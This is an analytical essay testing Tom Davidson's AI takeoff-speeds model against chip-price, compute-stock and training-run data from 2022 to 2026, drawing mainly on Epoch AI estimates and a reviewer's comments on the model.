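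Purchase prices moved less. Epoch AI puts the H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Sellers were still listing it at $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, according to *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a guide from Spheron, which rents out GPUs. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) notes that demand was still outstripping supply in November. The 49% figure leaves out these later developments because its data end in 2025. Epoch AI also uses a single price for each chip except the H100 and H200, so it would miss a later rise in the price of any other chip.

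Davidson's model ignores such price rises, so the 2026 shortage is not evidence against his forecast of hardware progress. Because of the shortage, though, AI companies' spending is growing faster than the number of chips they get.

### A check from training costs

Dividing the growth in training compute by the growth in training cost gives a second estimate of how fast FLOP/$ is growing. Epoch AI's older figure for compute growth was 4 to 5 times a year, and *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* put cost growth at 2.4 times a year. Together they imply FLOP/$ growth of 1.7 to 2.1 times a year, well above any direct measurement of chips.

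More recent figures close most of this gap. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, reports that compute grows by a factor of 5 a year and training cost by a factor of 3.5. Dividing the first by the second implies that FLOP/$ grows by a factor of about 1.43 a year, close to the 1.49 that Epoch AI measured directly.

The agreement is encouraging, but both inputs are rough. The 90% interval for the older cost figure ran from 2.0 to 2.9, which alone allows a range of 1.4 to 2.5 for FLOP/$. The compute and cost trends also come from different sets of models and different years. Developers may have kept their chips busier, which would raise compute without raising cost. Longer runs cannot explain much of the older gap, because a longer run uses up more of the hardware's value, which also raises that cost figure.

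Chips are also only part of the cost of developing a leading model. Server components make up 15% to 22% of it, and the network connecting the chips another 9% to 13%. If these get cheaper more slowly than computation does, the FLOP bought per dollar of training spending will grow more slowly than chip performance per dollar.

### Did research spending cause the speed-up?

Before 2022, research spending grew at very different rates across the chip industry. From 2016 to 2021 it grew 19% a year at NVIDIA and 17% at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips. Those rates already matched Davidson's assumption for the years after wake-up. TSMC's research spending grew only 4% to 5% a year, about the same as in the industry as a whole.

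In Davidson's model, industry-wide spending does not easily explain the observed progress. With cumulative spending growing at 5% a year, FLOP/$ should improve about 30% a year, below Epoch AI's interval. Even if wake-up had come at the beginning of 2023 and the whole industry had started raising its research budgets by 17% a year, cumulative spending would have grown only about 6% a year by the end of 2025, and FLOP/$ would have improved about 36% a year, at the bottom of the interval.

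A narrower measure of spending fits better. NVIDIA's research budget grew 14% a year from 2005 to 2021, while GPU performance per dollar grew 28% a year, which gives an r of about 2. If spending on AI chip design grew about 20% a year after 2022, the same r would produce the 40% rate that Epoch AI found. This calculation is rough because it treats annual spending as a proxy for the cumulative total and NVIDIA's research also covers other products. But it shows that the result depends on whose research spending is counted.

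Davidson concluded that the model might underestimate progress at first and overestimate it later. The *Takeoff speeds report* suggests that research on AI chips matters more in the short run, while designers can still adapt existing manufacturing technology to AI. Over longer periods, progress depends on the wider industry.

The chip data support the first half of that prediction. NVIDIA's V100, released in 2017, introduced tensor cores, circuits specialised for the matrix multiplication that AI relies on. Tensor cores made the V100 about six times as fast as the P100 in 16-bit arithmetic, while 32-bit speed rose by only about 70%. On a logarithmic scale, that step accounts for more than a third of the 16-bit speed gained between the P100 and the GB300. Between the H100 and the GB300, 16-bit speed again rose more than 32-bit speed, by 2.5-fold compared with 1.2-fold.

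So the faster progress since 2023 looks more like a gain from specialisation than evidence for an r of 5.2. NVIDIA may find more gains of this kind, but it cannot keep getting them from shorter number formats for long, because going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings and two more would leave a single bit.

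## The world's stock of AI chips and the share used in one run

Chips improved faster than Davidson assumed, and buyers also acquired far more of them. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson put the capacity of the world's discrete graphics processors at about 2e28 FLOP a year, which he got by doubling Lohn's estimate for one year's production. He guessed that spending on these processors would rise fivefold by 2030, or about 20% a year, although extrapolations of the AI chip market implied 15-fold growth. With FLOP/$ also doubling every three years, the world's capacity would grow about 32-fold, to roughly 6e29 FLOP a year in 2030.

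AI chips alone reached that level by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had by then sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, an H100 performs 1.979e15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, performing about 3.1e22 FLOP in a year of continuous running. Twenty million H100s could therefore perform about 6e29 FLOP a year.

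Lohn's figure could be too high or too low by a factor of ten, so the apparent five-year lead over the forecast is uncertain. Growth rates are a safer comparison.

### How fast spending grew

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. This is probably a little high, because the data cover NVIDIA from 2022 and Google from about the end of that year, but AMD, Huawei and Amazon only from 2024. Those three supplied about a quarter of the capacity sold in early 2024. If they had always supplied a quarter, their late entry into the data would add roughly ten percentage points a year to the measured growth.

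Growth has also slowed. The capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when NVIDIA's H100 arrived, and Epoch AI finds that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips.

Spending growth is capacity growth minus the improvement in FLOP/$, which ran at an instantaneous rate of about 40% a year from 2023 to 2025. Capacity growth of 3.3 times a year is an instantaneous rate of 119%, which leaves 79% for spending. Slower growth of 2.5 times a year is a rate of 92%, which leaves 52%.

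Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of NVIDIA's AI chip sales add up to about $10 billion in 2022, $29 billion in 2023 and more than $80 billion in 2024. Epoch AI applies one price to each type of chip, so the increase does not come from NVIDIA charging more for the same product.

| Measure of spending | Period | Multiple per year | Instantaneous rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's central guess after wake-up | n/a | 1.25 | 22% |
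| Davidson's threshold for surprise | n/a | 1.5 | 40% |
| NVIDIA's AI chip sales | 2022 to 2024 | 2.8 | about 104% |
| Total capacity, less FLOP/$ growth | since 2022 | 2.2 | 79% |
| Newly added capacity, less FLOP/$ growth | since 2024 | 1.7 | 52% |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 2025 | 1.7 | 53% |

Every measured rate is above 40%. Inflation accounts for only a few percentage points, and using Davidson's slower FLOP/$ growth would make the spending rates higher.

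The cloud companies' capital spending includes buildings and power equipment as well as chips, so its close agreement with the row above is partly luck. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that these companies were planning similar growth for the rest of the year. Meta alone expected to spend $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026, according to CNBC reporting cited in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026). Epoch AI expected global capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If chips made up even a third of that, the AI chip market would already have passed the 15-fold growth that Davidson thought too optimistic for 2030.

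### New production or displaced production

Davidson counted all discrete graphics processors, including those in gaming computers, while Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips. The number of AI chips can rise without new factories if manufacturers make fewer phone and laptop processors. Because the 22% mainly concerns the industry's total capacity, this shift could explain some or all of the gap.

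The best evidence on displacement is the share of chip production that AI chips use. *Measured from the feed* (2026) reports that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's production of advanced logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Over three years, the gap between 79% and 22% compounds to a factor of 5.5. If AI chips used about 2% of advanced logic production in 2022, the rise to 12% would account for the entire gap. A starting point of 2% is plausible, since NVIDIA sold only about 770,000 AI chips in all of 2022, while Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

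The 22% may still be a reasonable estimate of how fast the industry can expand, but it was a poor guide to how fast AI computing capacity would grow, because AI could also take over much more of the industry's existing capacity. AI still has room to do this. If total logic capacity grows 22% a year and spending on AI chips grows 53%, AI would not use half of all advanced logic until about 2030.

The same four designers used about 90% of advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory into one unit, and about 90% of high-bandwidth memory. This leaves little for them to take from other users, and *Measured from the feed* notes that new plants take several years to build. Packaging and memory are therefore more likely than logic to bring growth down towards Davidson's range.

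Switching production lines to AI chips also makes Davidson's two growth rates harder to separate. He counted it among the limits on growth in the global share, but it appears in Epoch AI's data as growth in the number of AI chips.

### The share used in the largest run

For PaLM, Lohn's figure gives a global share of 2.5e24 ÷ 2e28, or 0.0125%.

To compare PaLM's share with that of a recent run, both must be measured against the stock of AI chips alone. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips had grown 2.3 times a year since 2019. If it also grew at that rate in 2022, the year's sales of about 270,000 H100-equivalents imply a stock of about 210,000 at the start of the year and about 270,000 in April. The April stock could perform 8.4e27 FLOP a year, which puts PaLM's share at 0.03%. The true share is somewhat lower, because this estimate leaves out Google's own chips,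 on which PaLM was trained.

By the end of June 2025, companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 12 million H100s, which could perform 3.7e29 FLOP a year. Grok 4's training run used 5e26 FLOP, or 0.13% of that annual capacity. The stock in December 2026 is probably about 50 million H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI reported in November that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

| Run and date | World capacity, FLOP per year | Share | Room below 10% |
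|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, April 2022, all discrete graphics processors | 2e28 | 0.0125% | 800× |
| PaLM, April 2022, AI chips only | 8.4e27 | 0.03% | 340× |
| Grok 4, July 2025, AI chips only | 3.7e29 | 0.13% | 75× |
| Grok 4, December 2026, AI chips only | 1.6e30 | 0.03% | 320× |

From PaLM to Grok 4, the share grew about 46% a year if both denominators include only AI chips. With Lohn's denominator for PaLM, it grew about 73% a year, close to Davidson's 75%, but that figure compares two different kinds of stock. Davidson's inputs imply growth of about 55% a year before wake-up, because spending on the largest run rises 400-fold by 2030 while global spending rises fivefold. The share was therefore growing roughly as he expected in July 2025.

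The share used in one run has since fallen. The world now has more than four times as many AI chips as when xAI trained Grok 4, so if that is still the largest run, the share is back to its 2022 level. Even a run of 1.5e27 FLOP, Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next model, would use only about 0.1% of the present stock.

Davidson expected that in 2030 the share of the world's AI chips used in one run could still grow by a factor of 10 to 100. It could now grow by a factor of about 300. The share would have to grow by about 30% a year to reduce that factor to 100 by the end of 2030, and by nearly 90% a year to reduce it to 10.

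The 10% ceiling is generous, because 30% of the world's compute running for four months would reach it only if the chips ran at peak speed throughout. At 40% of peak, which is typical for large runs, the same chips would reach 4%, leaving room for the share used in one run to grow about 130-fold.

Individual companies' shares of the world's chips have not fallen in the same way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The 2025 figure was 10% to 15% of the AI chips then in operation. OpenAI has been acquiring chips faster than the world as a whole, but it uses most of them to serve customers and run experiments. Davidson's model has no separate term for how a company allocates its chips, so it cannot represent a company whose share of the world's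 compute rises while its largest run stays the same size.

### Has wake-up happened?

Judged by revenue, AI is far from the model's trigger, the point at which it can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. At Davidson's rate of $500 billion for each 1% of tasks, $45 billion corresponds to about 0.09% of tasks.

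Revenue is a poor measure of the trigger because customers keep much of the value, and "readily" in Davidson's definition includes work that AI could take over after a year of adjustment. Davidson acknowledges that the percentage of tasks would be hard to measure. By his definition, AI in 2026 may well be past 6%, especially in programming, where demand has grown fastest.

NVIDIA's AI sales more than quadrupled during 2023, although in June of that year Davidson estimated that AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks. He had written that impressive demonstrations might attract investment well before AI produced much value, but the simulation's investment trigger leaves out that possibility.

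Investment since then looks much like what Davidson described for the period after wake-up. Capital spending takes up most of the leading cloud companies' operating profits, and a shortage of chips has raised the price of renting them. Davidson assumed that supply would be the limit only after wake-up.

Companies still put a tiny fraction of the world's AI chips into any one run, whereas in Davidson's model that fraction rises quickly after wake-up. Growth in the stock of chips depends on a few firms. According to Epoch AI, five cloud companies owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Growth could stop if their shareholders lost patience, and Epoch AI warns that it is not guaranteed to continue after 2026.

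The case for wake-up is stronger for chip purchases. Their rise began in 2023, when automation was well below the model's 6% trigger, and has been gradual. Lowering the trigger to 1% would bring the model closer to events, but a single trigger would still control both chip purchases and the size of training runs, which have moved separately in practice.

### What faster growth does to takeoff

Growth in compute before AI can do 20% of tasks brings the start of takeoff forward. It affects the length of takeoff only by changing how much room is left for growth afterwards. A simple calculation of the size of this effect assumes a 10,000-fold gap between the two thresholds and no help from AI in its own development. It uses Davidson's growth rates of 25% for FLOP/$, 31% for software and 75% for the share of the world's AI chips used in one run.

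| Growth in chip spending | Room in the share: 10-fold | Room in the share: 300-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 22% a year | 8.9 years | 6.0 years |
| 53% a year | 6.3 years | 5.0 years |

The extra room shortens takeoff by almost three years if chip spending grows slowly and by just over one year if it grows quickly. AI's contribution to research, which made takeoff about 2.5 times as fast in Davidson's simulations, would shorten all four takeoff times.

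These differences have a modest effect compared with other inputs. Davidson varied each input from a cautious to an aggressive value and ranked them by their effect on takeoff speed. The compute needed for human-level AI and the gap between the thresholds came first, followed by the penalty for adding researchers in parallel, the returns to software research, and how much easier AI research is to automate than other work. The last two were the slowdown from tasks that AI cannot yet do and the extent to which longer thinking can replace training.

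The share of the world's AI chips used in one training run matters most for the fastest takeoffs. A tenth of Davidson's simulations produced a takeoff of less than ten months. He attributes takeoffs of under a year mostly to a small gap between the training compute needed for partial and full automation, combined with a share that can still rise a lot. Scaling up training runs early was supposed to remove this risk by raising the share in advance. Training runs did grow 200-fold in a little over three years, but the chip supply grew so fast that the share can still rise a lot.

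A training run 100 times the size of Grok 4's would need 5e28 FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, that would occupy about 8% of the world's current stock of AI chips for a year. If OpenAI still has 10% to 15% of the stock, it could finish the run in six to nine months using every chip it has. At Grok 4's price per FLOP, the run would cost about $49 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. A single developer could therefore make a sudden hundredfold jump with existing chips, but it would have to stop serving customers to do so. It has become much harder for a company to buy most of a year's output from NVIDIA or TSMC, as in Davidson's original scenario, because so many other buyers now want the chips.

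In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's draft raises several objections to how the model treats compute, but none to its figures for chip supply or the share used in one run. The reviewer argues that the model should not treat better algorithms as a simple multiplier on physical compute, because some of them help more at larger scale. The example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM grew with the amount of training. If a future advance behaved the same way, the model would understate effective compute by a factor of about 150 between 1e24 and 1e36 FLOP. However, the formula behind this estimate is based on a single design change, and it gives a factor of only 2.6 over the 200-fold increase in compute from PaLM to Grok 4.

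The reviewer's other main objection has held up better. Davidson's default settings did not let developers make up for a smaller training run by giving the AI longer to think. The reviewer thought developers would almost certainly make this trade, up to a limit of about a thousandfold. Developers now do so routinely with reasoning models. This is a use of chips that the default model leaves out, and it helps explain why the chip stock could grow so much while the largest run did not. Davidson found that including the trade brought full automation forward by about five years.

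The same reviewer suggested validating the model by starting it in 2012 and checking how well it predicted the next ten years. The chip data since 2022 allow a partial test of this kind, and the model's inputs for chip supply were too low.

Epoch AI's more recent analysis keeps Davidson's two stages but applies them to companies rather than single training runs. It assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity each year while the world's triples. At those rates, their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total supply, as Davidson's largest run does once it reaches its ceiling.

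In the second stage, Epoch AI calculates that the industry would have to more than double its capital spending each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, to keep compute growing fourfold a year. Davidson capped global spending on chips at 10% of world output. If spending started at 1% and grew 53% a year, it would reach the cap in a little over four years. Epoch AI thinks growth on this scale would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.
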